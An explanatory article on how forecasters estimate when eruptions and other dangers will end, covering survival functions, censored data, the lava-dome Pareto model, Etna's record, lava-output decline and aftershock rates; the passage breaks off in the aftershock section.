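# When Will the Danger End? How AI and Other Forecasting Models Should Report That They Do Not Know

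## What it means to forecast the end of a danger

A forecast of the end of a danger is an estimate of how much longer an eruption, an epidemic, an earthquake sequence or a war will last. Officials need it to plan shelters and supplies, and families need it to decide whether to wait or move away. Most people who ask want a date, but scientists can rarely give one. People now also ask language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which can rarely give a date either.

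The eruption that began under the Bismarck Sea, north of Papua New Guinea, on 8 May 2026 is an example. Seismometers recorded a small swarm of earthquakes, satellite images then showed steam and discoloured water, and within days rafts of pumice, a volcanic rock light enough to float, were drifting away. It was "unclear" how long the eruption would last, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *New Eruption in the Bismarck Sea* (2026), and past eruptions nearby offered little guidance. One in 1972, about 16 km away, lasted four days, and one in 1957, about 100 km away, lasted nearly four years. Steve Saunders of the Rabaul Volcano Observatory, who was monitoring the volcano (provisionally named Titan Ridge), said in RNZ's *Could the rare submarine volcano erupting in PNG blow big?* (2026) that it could carry on for years or "it could stop tomorrow". That depended on the size of the magma chamber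 feeding the vent, which nobody knew.

### The basic terms

Volcanologists distinguish a forecast from a prediction. The National Academies' *Forecasting Eruptions* (2017) defines a forecast as probabilistic and a prediction as a deterministic statement that will prove correct or incorrect. For example, "The eruption will stop on 1 July" is a prediction, while "There is an even chance that it will stop within seven weeks" is a forecast, which no single outcome can refute. Saunders listed possibilities without giving their probabilities, which is neither a forecast nor a prediction.

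A complete end-date forecast is a survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), where T is the danger's total duration. It gives the probability, for every length of time t, that the danger will still be going on after t. The Global Volcanism Program's *How long does an eruption last?*, a page from the Smithsonian Institution's catalogue of eruptions, gives enough data for a rough survival function for volcanoes in general. Of the eruptions with accurate durations, 10% lasted no longer than a day, the median was about seven weeks, and few lasted more than three years. So S is about 0.9 at one day, 0.5 at seven weeks and small at three years.

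The hazard rate is the chance that the danger ends in the next short interval, given that it has not ended yet. A high hazard rate is therefore good news here. In the Smithsonian figures, the rate is 10% for the first day. Of every 90 eruptions that outlast that day, 50 are still going at seven weeks, which is equivalent to a constant daily chance of ending of about 1.2% over the 48 days between. An eruption that outlasts its first day is thus much less likely to end on a typical day in the following weeks than it was on the first.

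For an eruption that is still in progress, only a minimum duration is known, and statisticians call such a case a censored observation. Stromboli in Italy, for example, has been erupting for more than 2,400 years and has not stopped. *The Longevity of Lava Dome Eruptions* (Wolpert, Ogburn and Calder, 2016) fits a statistical model to 177 eruptions that built lava domes, which are mounds of thick lava piled up over a vent. Leaving out the ongoing eruptions would make dome eruptions seem shorter than they are, because 89% of the 163 finished eruptions had lasted less than six years, while 13 of the 14 still in progress had already lasted ten years or more.

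All these numbers also depend on the reference class, the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the present one. For Titan Ridge, the forecaster could use all recorded eruptions, which have a median duration of seven weeks, but most of those happened on land. Submarine eruptions would be a closer match, but scientists have "so few observations" of them, as the volcanologist Adam Soule put it in Scientific American's *Secret eruption offers tantalizing glimpse of underwater volcanism* (2026). The closest matches by location are the eruptions of 1957 and 1972, whose durations differ by a factor of more than 300. By 15 May the new eruption had already outlasted the one from 1972, which left only the 1957 eruption as a useful comparison.

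Reference classes were more useful for forecasting how explosive the eruption would become. Simon Carn, a volcanologist at Michigan Tech, told NASA Earth Observatory that it was unlikely to become highly explosive because it seemed to be near a spreading centre, where two plates pull apart. The most explosive eruptions usually occur along subduction zones. This comparison did not help forecast how long the eruption would last.

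A forecaster can be honest about all this and still be of little use. Calibration means that stated probabilities match outcomes, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast is. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. For most eruptions, "between one day and three years" would be a well-calibrated interval if the forecaster attached the right percentage to it, but a fishing community could not plan around it. "Between five and nine weeks" is far sharper, but a forecaster who claimed the same confidence for it would usually be wrong.

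Research will reduce some, but not all, of the width of an honest interval. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, as with a coin not yet flipped, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, but looking would settle the matter only for the covered coin. They then suppose that the coin came from a trickster and may have two heads. The uncertainty is now about the model of the coin, and they judge that this uncertainty cannot readily be expressed as a number. This last condition, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities, is called deep uncertainty.

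The Titan Ridge eruption involved each of these kinds of uncertainty. In May scientists had little clarity or consensus about which feature was erupting or how deep the vent had been. This uncertainty was epistemic, and data reduced it. By November Simon Plank and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Earth Observation News' *Fwd* (2026), had estimated that the vent was 400 to 700 metres deep before the eruption. The uncertainty about how long the eruption would last was closer to deep uncertainty. According to the National Academies, no single physics-based model covers the full range of volcanic behaviour, and scientists have been far better at detecting the onset of unrest than at anticipating how an eruption will develop once it has begun.

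### Deciding what counts as the end

A survival function needs a definition of T, so someone has to define when the danger is over. Even the start has to be defined. At Titan Ridge, underwater sound began at 08:04 UTC on 8 May, 17 minutes before the first regional seismic detection and 17 hours before anything was visible from orbit. A difference of hours hardly matters for an eruption that lasts several weeks, but disagreements about the end can run to years.

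The oldest of the common rules comes from a 1981 catalogue by the Smithsonian volcanologist Tom Simkin and colleagues, which treated a quiet spell of up to three months as a pause and anything longer as a gap between two eruptions. The Smithsonian's *Current Eruptions* (2020) still defines a "continuing" eruption as one without a break of at least three months, and the USGS's *GVP map showing the 48 volcanoes that were in a continuing eruption* (2022) uses the same definition. A volcano can therefore be listed as "continuing" on a day when it is not erupting. The 2020 list had 46 volcanoes, although only around 20 are erupting on a typical day, and *Current Eruptions* includes a warning that some of the listed eruptions might already have ended.

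At Kīlauea in Hawaii, scientists usually consider an eruption over after more than 90 days of quiet. The volcano's record since 1823 supports this rule with one exception, according to the USGS's *What defines an eruption pause?* (2021): a pause of three and a half months during the eruption of 1969–74. The longest pause in the stop-and-start early years of the Puʻuʻōʻō eruption, from 1983 to 1986, was 65 days.

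Lava domes require a longer wait before an eruption is declared over, because they are known to stop growing and start again weeks, months or years later. Wolpert and colleagues count episodes of dome growth as one eruption if the quiet between them lasts less than two years, if the literature describes the volcano as continuously active, or if signs of unrest stay above background levels throughout the quiet. By these criteria, 419 episodes of dome growth make up 228 eruptions, and Merapi in Indonesia has been in a single eruption since August 1768. Wolpert and colleagues warn that their results are not directly comparable with those of an earlier study that measured the shorter episodes. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, the Soufrière Hills volcano has had phases of activity separated by up to two years with no surface activity, and the three-month rule would have counted the longest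 of those pauses as the end of the eruption.

How much the choice matters is easiest to see with one set of dates. Kīlauea began erupting on 20 December 2020, and the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory judged on 27 May 2021 that the eruption had paused. The observatory named 24 August as the day after which it would probably be over. That day passed quietly. On 29 September, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2022) recorded, lava returned to the summit. By the 90-day rule these were two eruptions, and the first had lasted about five months. By a two-year rule there was only one, and on 29 September it was in its tenth month. A resident who asked on 1 September whether the eruption was over would have heard "very probably" under the first rule. Under the second, the answer would have been that nobody could say before the spring of 2023. (Wolpert and colleagues wrote their rule for domes and would not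 apply it here. The volcano did the same thing whichever rule one picks.)

A longer waiting period leads to fewer false declarations that a danger has ended, but the answer comes too late to help many of the people who asked. Using a waiting period also gives the end two possible dates, the day of the last activity and the day the waiting period runs out. Forecasters should say which one they mean.

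A danger can stop many times without ending, as Kīlauea's next long eruption shows. From 23 December 2024 to mid-June 2026, the volcano produced 49 episodes of lava fountaining, each followed by a pause. The observatory counts them as one eruption because the lava keeps coming from the same two vents and volcanic unrest continues during the pauses. The USGS's *What is the difference between an eruption and an episode?* (2026) gives a five-day window, 23 to 27 June, for the start of episode 50. Of the eruption as a whole, it states, "We don't know when or how this eruption will end". The two statements are compatible because the start of an episode and the end of an eruption are different things to forecast.

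Wars raise a legal version of the same problem. A ceasefire stops the shooting, perhaps only for a while, whereas a peace settlement is supposed to resolve the conflict. The armistice of July 1953 halted the Korean War after about three years of fighting, but seventy years later there was still no peace treaty. An analyst who said in 1952 that the war would probably end within about a year was right if the armistice counts as the end, but wrong if only a treaty does. A ceasefire has a recorded time and a signed agreement, but people find out whether it will hold by waiting, as they do with a quiet volcano.

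The question "When will the Titan Ridge eruption end?" can therefore be answered only in a longer form, such as "What is the probability that the last eruptive activity before a three-month break will fall before 1 August?" By about the end of June, Saunders was saying that activity had abated in the past week or two (Blades, 2026, *Bougainville volcano ups gears, as Titan Ridge submarine volcano cools off*). Even if it had stopped completely on the last day of that month, the eruption would still have counted as ongoing until the end of September under the three-month rule.

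### Stopping, safety and the lifting of restrictions

Even a well-defined end may not be what the person asking has in mind. "When will it end?" can mean "when will it stop?", "when will it be safe?" or "when will they let us back in?", and the answers can be years apart.

On 2 November 2026, scientists in New Zealand lowered the alert level for Whakaari/White Island from 3 to 2. They had seen no evidence of eruptive activity since 29 October and said that the eruption "appears to have stopped". SunLive's headline, *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026), is more definite. The scientists also warned that sudden explosive eruptions remained possible, with little or no warning, and the island had no working instruments that might have helped. Significant effects on the mainland, some 48 km away, were unlikely. So although the eruption had apparently stopped, a visitor at the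 crater would have faced a greater risk than a household on the coast. Safety depends on where people are and on how much risk they, or the officials responsible for them, will accept, so a forecast of when a place will be safe has to state that level of risk.

Restrictions follow yet another timetable because officials set them. Gulf News' *Philippines' Taal Volcano blasts ash 4,000 metres into the sky* reports that an eruption at Taal on 8 October 2026 lasted five minutes, and that residents of three lakeshore villages had to leave because of ash and a strong smell of sulphur. The national volcanology agency warned that minor eruptions could recur and that volcanic gas could still build up. Entry to the volcano's island remained forbidden, as before, because the island is a Permanent Danger Zone. Forecasting when that ban will end would mean forecasting a decision by the authorities, which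 no model of the volcano could do.

People use the term "all-clear" both for a statement that a danger has ended and for permission to stop taking precautions. Officials may have good reasons to announce the two on different days.

The harm in the Bismarck Sea outlasted the activity that caused it. While Saunders was saying that the volcano now produced little pumice, people in Manus Province told RNZ Pacific that pumice was still a problem and was increasingly affecting the smaller outer islands. Local media reported that in early June it was up to several metres thick on some shores and had cut communities off from the water. The University of Tasmania's *Floating volcanic rock is disrupting life in Papua New Guinea* warned that the problem would last a long time. NASA Earth Observatory's *Pumice Rafts Encroach on Admiralty Islands* (2026) reports that pumice from earlier eruptions has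 stayed afloat for months to years. A fisher who asks when the problem will end therefore needs a forecast of the rafts and currents more than a forecast of the volcano.

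## Estimating the time remaining from the time already elapsed

Once a forecaster has decided what counts as the end and which past cases to use, a forecast for a danger in progress needs one more number: the time s for which the danger has already lasted. The forecaster sets aside every past case that ended sooner than s and looks at how much longer the others went on. In terms of the survival function, the probability that the danger lasts at least a further time u is

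P(T > s + u | T > s) = S(s + u) / S(s).

In the Smithsonian figures for volcanoes in general, for example, an eruption that has lasted more than a day has about a 56% chance (0.5/0.9) of still going at seven weeks, compared with 50% for one that has just begun. In this case, the elapsed time makes a late end more likely. For other dangers, it can make an early end more likely or have no effect, depending on the shape of S.

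### Three shapes of survival function

In the simplest case, the exponential curve S(t) = e^(−λt), the hazard rate λ never changes. The chance of lasting a further time u after lasting s is S(s + u)/S(s) = e^(−λu). This does not depend on s, so knowing the elapsed time does not help the forecaster estimate the time remaining. A radioactive atom, for example, has the same chance of decaying in the next hour however long it has existed.

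The hazard rate rises when a danger uses up a limited supply of something. In December 1997, scientists assessing the eruption of Soufrière Hills, on Montserrat, had evidence of such a limit. Five prehistoric dome eruptions there had each produced about half a cubic kilometre of lava, and at its current rate the new eruption would match them in about three more years. If every eruption draws on a similar supply, an eruption becomes more likely to end with each year that passes. But this one continued, with pauses, until February 2010 and produced more than a cubic kilometre of lava, according to Wadge, Voight and colleagues in *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*.

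With a heavy-tailed distribution, the hazard rate falls over time, so the longer the danger has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. This can happen even if each eruption has a constant hazard rate, provided the rate is high for some eruptions and low for others. Those with high rates tend to end first, so a long elapsed time is evidence that the eruption in progress has a low rate.

The table shows how much these shapes can differ. All three curves start with the same median duration, 16 months. The rising-hazard column uses a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k), with k = 2. The heavy-tailed column uses a curve for lava domes, which the next part explains.

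| Time already elapsed | Median time remaining: rising hazard | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 16 months | 3 years 3 months |
| 5 years | 2 months | 16 months | 10 years 11 months |

A forecaster who knows only that the typical eruption lasts 16 months cannot tell which column applies. Most of the evidence for distinguishing the columns comes from the longest eruptions, which are also the rarest.

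### The lava-dome model

Wolpert and colleagues chose a heavy-tailed curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, for the 177 dome eruptions in their data:

S(t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α).

The scale β, in years, sets how soon the curve starts to fall, and the shape α sets how quickly it falls later. The best fit to all 177 eruptions has α = 0.6487 and β = 0.7018 years. With these values, about 56% of dome eruptions last more than one year, 26% more than five, 17% more than ten and 4% more than a century. For long durations, about 64% of the eruptions that reach a given duration go on to reach twice that duration.

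An exponential curve with the same median implies that only about one of the 177 eruptions should have lasted more than ten years. The generalised Pareto implies about 30, and the actual number was 27. In a formal test, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one in the data would be about 8 × 10⁻²⁷ if durations followed the exponential distribution. For the generalised Pareto it is 0.16, which gives no strong reason to reject that curve but does not prove it right.

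The forecast for an eruption in progress follows from the formula for S. Dividing S(s + u) by S(s) gives

P(T > s + u | T > s) = (1 + u/(β + s))^(−α),

which is the original curve with β + s in place of β. The median time remaining is the value of u at which this probability equals one half. Setting it to one half and solving for u gives

median time remaining = (β + s)(2^(1/α) − 1).

With α = 0.6487, the second factor is about 1.91. A new dome eruption (s = 0) therefore has a median of 0.70 × 1.91, or about 1.3 years. In March 2015, when the data end, Sinabung in Indonesia had been erupting for 1.49 years, which gives 4.2 more. Soufrière Hills had reached 19.7 years by the authors' definition, which gives about 39 more. Each year that an eruption survives adds 1.9 years to the median time remaining. (Gott's rule, by which the median time remaining equals the time elapsed, is the special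 case in which α is 1 and β is negligible.)

The hazard rate is α/(β + t). At this rate, a new dome eruption has about a 7% chance of ending in its first month, but one that has lasted ten years has only about a 0.5% chance of ending in the next month.

### Why the forecasts use medians

The mean duration equals the area under the survival function. For the generalised Pareto, the mean is β/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, as it is for lava domes, the mean is infinite. The mean can be infinite even if every eruption ends, because the probability of a very long eruption shrinks too slowly to offset its length.

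The mean under the fitted curve depends heavily on where long eruptions are cut off. If every eruption longer than a century counted as exactly 100 years, the mean would be about 9 years. It would be about 24 years with a cut-off of 1,000 years, and about 56 with a cut-off of 10,000. Real eruptions must have some maximum length, but 177 cases provide very little information about what it is, and therefore little about the mean.

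Averages of real data are unstable for the same reason. Merapi's eruption, which has lasted 246.6 years so far, alone adds 1.4 years to the average duration of the 177 eruptions, more than the median duration of a new eruption. Wolpert and colleagues therefore report medians and quartiles, which are finite for any α. The quartiles are the times by which an eruption has a 25% and a 75% chance of having ended.

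An average duration can mislead people who are waiting for a danger to end. The scientists on Montserrat in 1997 also had a global average to consider, a mean of five years for 167 historic dome eruptions. The eruption on Montserrat was then about 2.4 years old, so subtracting its age from the mean would suggest that it had 2.6 years left. But the curve fitted in 2016 gives a median of about six more years for a dome eruption of that age.

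### What happens without the ongoing cases

Fourteen of the 177 eruptions had not ended when the data were collected, so their full durations were unknown. They can still be included in the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are for given values of α and β. An eruption that ended after t years contributes the probability density at t, and one still going after t years contributes S(t), the probability of lasting at least that long. The fitted α and β are the values that maximize the product of all these terms.

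The effect is clearest in the 30 eruptions of dacite and rhyolite, two silica-rich and usually sticky kinds of magma. Twenty-nine had ended, all within ten years and 26 within five. An exponential curve with a mean of about three years fits their durations well. The other eruption, at Santa María in Guatemala, had been going for 92 years. Under the exponential curve, the chance of an eruption lasting that long is less than one in a trillion. When Santa María is included, the fitted curve is a generalised Pareto, and the chance is about 0.4%.

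Almost all the evidence for a heavy tail in this group thus comes from one eruption, Santa María, which may be unusual. Many domes of this type are associated with magma chambers that are already depleted, in some cases after a large explosive eruption. At Santa María, by one account that Wolpert and colleagues mention, falling rock blocked the vent in 1902 and stopped the explosive eruption early, which left magma to feed the domes. This is a reason to treat Santa María as a separate case, but to set it aside when assessing a new dacite eruption, a forecaster would need to know that nothing similar had happened at the new site.

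Among eruptions of andesite, which contains less silica, the tail does not depend on a single case. The 94 completed eruptions give α = 1.09, and adding the 11 ongoing ones lowers it to 0.58. For Soufrière Hills, an andesite volcano, the median time remaining would have been about 19 years based on the completed eruptions alone, but is 47 years based on all 105. A forecaster whose catalogue lists only eruptions with an end date would get the lower figure even with correct arithmetic.

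### The forecasts for Soufrière Hills and Sinabung

If the kind of magma affects how long eruptions last, including it in the model might improve a forecast, so Wolpert and colleagues compared three versions. The first treats all 177 eruptions alike, the second fits a separate curve to each of three magma types, and the third lets α and β vary smoothly with silica content. They also ran the third in a Bayesian form, which averages over many plausible values of α and β instead of treating the best-fitting values as known, as the other versions do. The table gives the years remaining from 15 March 2015.

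| Version | Soufrière Hills: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Sinabung: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eruptions alike | 11.4 | 38.9 | 152.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| Separate magma types | 13.1 | 47.1 | 203.7 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 21.1 |
| Silica content | 10.5 | 35.2 | 131.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 14.7 |
| Silica content, Bayesian | 10.3 | 35.0 | 138.6 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 16.7 |

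The last row gives the published forecast of 10 to 139 years for Soufrière Hills (median 35) and 1 to 17 years for Sinabung (median 4). The data do not settle which version of the model is best. The versions that use magma type or silica score best on one standard criterion for comparing models, but the simplest version scores best on another, which penalises complexity more heavily. For these two volcanoes, the choice of version matters less than the width of the range in any single row.

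The published ranges run from the lower to the upper quartile, so each has only a 50% chance of containing the outcome. A 90% interval from the simplest version would be too wide to help in planning an evacuation, running from about 1.7 to 2,000 years for Soufrière Hills and from about two months to 220 years for Sinabung.

A probability for a particular planning horizon is more useful. The Bayesian version gave Soufrière Hills a 75.5% chance of continuing for more than ten years, and Sinabung a 33.7% chance. These figures are uncertain because nobody knows α and β exactly. The 90% range was 65% to 84% for Soufrière Hills and 18% to 50% for Sinabung. More data on past eruptions would narrow these ranges, which reflect epistemic uncertainty. Even if α and β were known exactly, there would still be aleatory uncertainty about when a particular eruption will stop.

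A volcano disaster team run by the USGS and the US aid agency USAID used the Sinabung forecast to tell Indonesia's Geological Agency that the eruption would most likely continue for several more years. According to Wolpert and colleagues, this played a role in decisions about long-term evacuations. Although "several more years" gives no end date, a government can conclude from it that evacuees will need more than tents.

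### Where the two volcanoes stand in 2026

Activity at Sinabung continued into 2021. Especially strong eruptions on 13 and 14 May sent ash as high as 12 km, according to VolcanoDiscovery, a volcano-monitoring website. The volcano then went quiet for about five years. On 31 August 2026, it sent ash and smoke 3,500 metres above the summit (AP, *Eruption of Sinabung volcano on Indonesia’s Sumatra island prompts higher alert*, 2026). On 17 October, the Geological Agency lowered the alert from level III to level II because earthquakes and emissions had declined, but residents still had to stay away from the summit (Okezone, *Status Gunung Sinabung Turun ke Waspada, Warga Tetap Dilarang Mendekati Puncak*, 2026).

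Whether the 2015 forecast did well again depends on what counts as one eruption. Its median end date was May 2019, and its middle 50% ran from mid-2016 to late 2031. VolcanoDiscovery counts a new eruption from 8 August 2020, so the forecast eruption had ended by then. If the eruption lasted until 2021 under the lava-dome study's two-year rule, it continued for more than six years after the forecast date, which is longer than the median but well inside the range. If unrest never fell to background levels between 2021 and 2026, the same eruption could still be going, which is also inside the range.

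One outcome inside a 50% range is weak evidence that the range was right, but it can help to choose between models that disagree sharply. The heavy-tailed model gave the eruption a probability of about 42% of lasting until at least May 2021, while an exponential curve with the same starting median would have given it about 4%. If the eruption did last that long, the result favours the heavy-tailed model by roughly ten to one. Testing whether the 42% was well calibrated would take many forecasts. The fourteen eruptions in progress in 2015 would together make a better test. The simplest version of the model implies that three or four of them should have ended by November 2026.

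Soufrière Hills is a harder case because the eruption may have ended before the forecast was made. Lava last emerged in February 2010. By March 2015 the quiet had lasted five years, while no earlier pause since 1995 had lasted much more than two. Wolpert and colleagues counted the eruption as ongoing because unrest continued, but they stressed that their forecast assumed the quiet was a pause and not the start of a long dormancy.

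That assumption now looks doubtful. In a statement of 6 November 2026, the Montserrat Volcano Observatory referred to "the end of the 1995-2010 eruptive period", as quoted in Discover Montserrat's *Soufrière Hills Volcano Continues to Show Declining Levels of Unrest, MVO Reports* (2026). If the eruption ended in 2010, it lasted less than 15 years and had already stopped when the forecast was made. But the observatory still records some unrest, so under the lava-dome study's rule the eruption could be in its thirty-second year and already past the forecast's lower quartile of ten more years.

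With 31 years entered as the elapsed time, the simplest model gives a median of about 60 more years, even though the volcano has produced no lava since 2010 and its unrest is fading. The model cannot account for this quiet because its only input about the eruption's progress is the time since it began. A longer time since the last activity suggests that less time remains.

Bebbington and Jenkins (2019), in *Intra-eruption forecasting*, built a model that uses the time already elapsed. They divided 698 eruptions into phases, such as lava flows, minor explosions and quiet spells, and estimated how likely each phase was to lead to each of the others or to the end of the eruption. In the example they plot, the probability that an eruption has ended rises as the quiet lengthens. The rise also depends on what came before the quiet, since some kinds of renewed activity remain more likely after a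 longer active phase.

The model was compared with expert judgement for the 2012 eruption of Te Maari in New Zealand, which had two small explosions, on 6 August and 21 November. After the first, experts with access to monitoring data estimated the probability of 30 days of quiet, and their estimates rose quickly towards 100%. The model's probability that the eruption was over rose more slowly. Neither set of estimates predicted the second explosion, but the model's allowed a greater chance of one. The model may overstate the chance that an eruption will continue, because its data include only eruptions with more than one phase, which make up an estimated 35% to 40% of recorded historical eruptions. The data also leave out ongoing eruptions, which causes the opposite error.

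After sixteen quiet years, people on Montserrat now ask whether the volcano will start again. In a talk at Oxford, the observatory's director, Graham Ryan, put the probability of significant volcanic activity within a year at 15.6% and the probability of renewed activity within 30 years at about 48%. Both figures come from a local news report, Discover Montserrat's *Volcano Still Active, But Creating New Opportunities for Montserrat, Says MVO Director* (2026). A steady 15.6% a year would mean a probability of more than 99% over 30 years, so the two figures probably refer to different kinds of activity. Without a definition of each, residents cannot tell which probability matters for deciding whether to rebuild.

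### Choosing the record: Etna

The lava-dome model pools eruptions worldwide. If a volcano has a long written record, a forecaster can use its past eruptions as the reference class instead, but then has to decide how far back to go.

Mount Etna in Sicily is one of the best-documented volcanoes. Its flank eruptions, which break out on the slopes and not at the summit, are the main danger to towns because their lava travels further and reaches lower ground. *The duration of volcanic eruptions* (2014), a thesis from the Open University, compares four kinds of curve on records from Etna, Kīlauea, Iceland and Piton de la Fournaise on the island of Réunion. The log-logistic curve often fits best. Its survival function is

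S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/σ)^β),

where σ is the median duration and β is now a shape parameter (it was a scale in the lava-dome model). When β is 1 or less, the hazard rate falls throughout. When β is greater than 1, the hazard rate rises at first and then falls.

For Etna's flank eruptions from 1600 to 2010, the best-fitting log-logistic curve has β = 0.94 and σ = 40.56 days. Starting the record in 1670 changes these to 1.00 and 33.00 days. A log-logistic curve with β = 1 is the same as a generalised Pareto curve with α = 1, so the curve for the record starting in 1670 belongs to both families.

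| | Record 1600–2010 | Record 1670–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Eruptions with usable durations | 58 | 51 |
| Longest eruption | 3,653 days | 473 days |
| Chance of lasting more than a week | 84% | 82% |
| Chance of lasting more than 30 days | 57% | 52% |
| Chance of lasting more than a year | 11% | 8% |
| Duration with a 66% chance of being exceeded | 20 days | 17 days |
| Duration with a 33% chance of being exceeded | 86 days | 67 days |

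The two records differ by only seven eruptions, but three of those lasted longer than any flank eruption since. The median duration was 190 days for 1600–1669 and 24 days for 1670–1971. In a statistical test, the early eruptions differed from the later ones by more than chance would easily explain. A plausible physical reason is that Etna seems to have had a shallow magma reservoir before 1670, which drained during the seventeenth century.

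That is a reason to leave the seven out, but the reservoir could form again, which is a reason to keep them. Some volcanologists think that Etna goes through cycles lasting about a century or more, and eruptions have become more frequent since 1971. A forecaster who starts the record in 1670 assumes that the old conditions will not return soon, and cannot test that assumption with 51 eruptions from a period without those conditions.

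The choice of record hardly matters for short durations. Even the 33% figure changes by only 19 days, less than the statistical margin of 29 days on the longer record's estimate. The gap between the records widens for an eruption in progress. A new eruption has a median duration of 41 days on the longer record and 33 on the shorter. If it is still going after two weeks, the median time remaining is about 59 days on the longer record and 47 on the shorter.

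The tails of both curves are less reliable than the rest. The curve for 1670–2010 implies that about three of the 51 eruptions should have lasted more than 473 days, but none did. The fit still passes a standard test. That test compares the curve with the data over the whole range, so it can miss a poor match among the few longest eruptions. The 8% chance of an eruption lasting more than a year therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve.

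Eruption records from before 1600 would add cases but bias the sample. Early chroniclers were more likely to record the most damaging eruptions, and their accounts include few short ones. Adding these records would make a typical eruption look longer than it is.

How long an eruption lasts may also depend on where it occurs. Eruptions in the sector around Etna's southern rift have a median duration of 84 days, compared with 18 days in the north-eastern sector. With only 29 eruptions in the first group and 23 in the second, statistical tests cannot rule out that the difference is due to chance, and the model pools them. People in a town below the southern rift might still want to plan for the longer duration, since tests on so few eruptions could miss a real difference.

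## Physical signs that a danger is ending

A forecast based only on past durations and elapsed time usually gives a wide range of end dates, because it leaves out the danger's current state. Measurements can narrow that range if something declines as the end approaches, such as lava flow or new infections. The forecaster fits a curve to the decline and extends it to the level at which the danger counts as over. This works only if the decline keeps following the same curve and the forecaster knows that level.

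### Lava output

In 1981 the British volcanologist Geoff Wadge proposed that the output of many lava-flow eruptions rises quickly to a peak and then declines slowly until the eruption ends. The magma chamber behaves somewhat like an inflated balloon. As magma escapes, the pressure drops and the flow weakens. In the simplest version the decline is exponential,

Q(t) = Q₀e^(−t/τ),

where Q₀ is the peak output, t is the time since the peak and τ is the time in which output falls to about 37% of its starting value. An exponential curve never reaches zero, so the forecaster has to assume that the eruption stops when output falls to some fraction f of the peak. The time from the peak to the end is then τ ln(1/f).

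Wadge had few measurements because taking them meant dangerous work close to the lava. Since 2000, two NASA satellites have measured the heat of active volcanoes four times a day, and researchers can calculate lava output from the heat. In *Predicting the end of lava flow-forming eruptions from space*, Bonny and Wright (2017) used these data to reconstruct the output of 104 eruptions at 34 volcanoes. They fitted the decline in each eruption's output separately and updated the fit with every new observation.

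Their best-known result is for Kizimen, a volcano in Kamchatka, Russia, that began producing lava in March 2011. A curve fitted to 102 days of observations gave a total duration of 210 days, and the actual duration was 212. For an eruption of Piton de la Fournaise in December 2005, three days of data gave a duration of nine days, and the eruption stopped on the tenth. Loomis reported in the science magazine Eos that Bonny had expected the model to be too simple to work.

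However, Bonny and Wright made all these forecasts in retrospect, and only 32 of the 104 eruptions followed Wadge's curve. Another eight had two peaks before the decline, and the method worked for them if the curve restarted at the second peak. In 13 eruptions, output peaked early but then settled into a long, weak flow. The other 51 had no recognisable pattern. The method could not predict the end of any eruption in these last two groups, which make up 62% of the total.

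A forecaster working during an eruption also has to identify its group. An eruption that will settle into a long, weak flow can look at first like one that is about to end. According to Bonny, identifying the type takes about as long as forecasting the duration. In an earlier conference abstract, *Predicting the End of Lava-Flow-Forming Eruptions from Space* (2015), she and Wright tried a single decay constant for eruptions worldwide. This would have allowed a forecast as soon as output peaked, whereas fitting each eruption separately means waiting until part of the decline has happened.

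Researchers forecast the end of the 2021 eruption on La Palma, in the Canary Islands, while it was still under way. The ground was sinking as the magma reservoir below it emptied. *La Palma (Canary Islands) eruption 2021* (Charco, González and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used satellite positioning data to estimate when the sinking would stop. On day 38, one of their models gave a total duration of 86 ± 7 days. The eruption lasted 85 days and 9 hours.

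Nobody could use this forecast at the time, because the figure of 86 days depended on assuming that the eruption would stop after the pressure had dropped by 1% of its initial excess. The team could not know the right percentage in advance, and other percentages gave other dates. *The 2021 La Palma (Canary Islands) Eruption Ending Forecast* concludes that a precise forecast would have been possible only after about twice the time constant of the decline, when an exponential signal has already fallen to 14% of its starting value.

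Burton, Esse and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the evolution of the 2021 Tajogaite eruption, La Palma*, found that sulphur dioxide emissions from the same eruption declined exponentially and that the eruption ended when they had dropped below 6% of their fitted maximum. The decline was predictable after the first third of the eruption, but the 6% became known only when the eruption stopped. In the formula above, halving the stopping level f from 0.06 to 0.03 moves the predicted end from 2.8τ to 3.5τ after the peak, which is 25% later. The measured 6% could serve as a starting point for the next eruption on La Palma, though one case cannot show how much the level varies.

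In at least one real-time success, volcanologists used falling lava output to forecast the end of Iceland's Bárðarbunga eruption in February 2015, according to Gizmodo. That eruption came from a simple fissure and declined steadily. Even a volcano where the method has worked can behave differently the next time. In *Impact of the 2007 caldera collapse to eruptive variability*, Campus, Villeneuve and colleagues sorted 37 eruptions of Piton de la Fournaise into five groups whose differences a single falling-pressure model does not explain.

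A drop in output can also be a bad sign. Eruptions can end because pressure falls or because crystallising magma plugs the vent, and a plug can trap gas. In *Forecasting the Beginning, Middle, and End of Eruptions* (2015), Pallister, McCausland and colleagues warn that a rapid fall in lava and gas, along with more earthquakes, may mean the vent is blocked, which can lead to an explosion. They recommend combining the trend in output with other evidence, including the durations and volumes of past eruptions, ground movement and changes in the lava itself.

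### Aftershocks

Aftershocks decline more regularly than lava, but the decline has no end. Their rate follows the Omori–Utsu law,

n(t) = K/(t + c)^p,

where n(t) is the number of aftershocks per day t days after the main earthquake, or mainshock. K sets how productive the sequence is, c is a short delay before the decline begins, and p sets how fast the rate falls. In most sequences p is close to 1, so there are about ten times as many aftershocks on the first day as on the tenth.

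Adding up the rate between two times t₁ and t₂ gives the expected number of aftershocks between them. With p = 1 the result is

N = K ln((t₂ + c)/(t₁ + c)).

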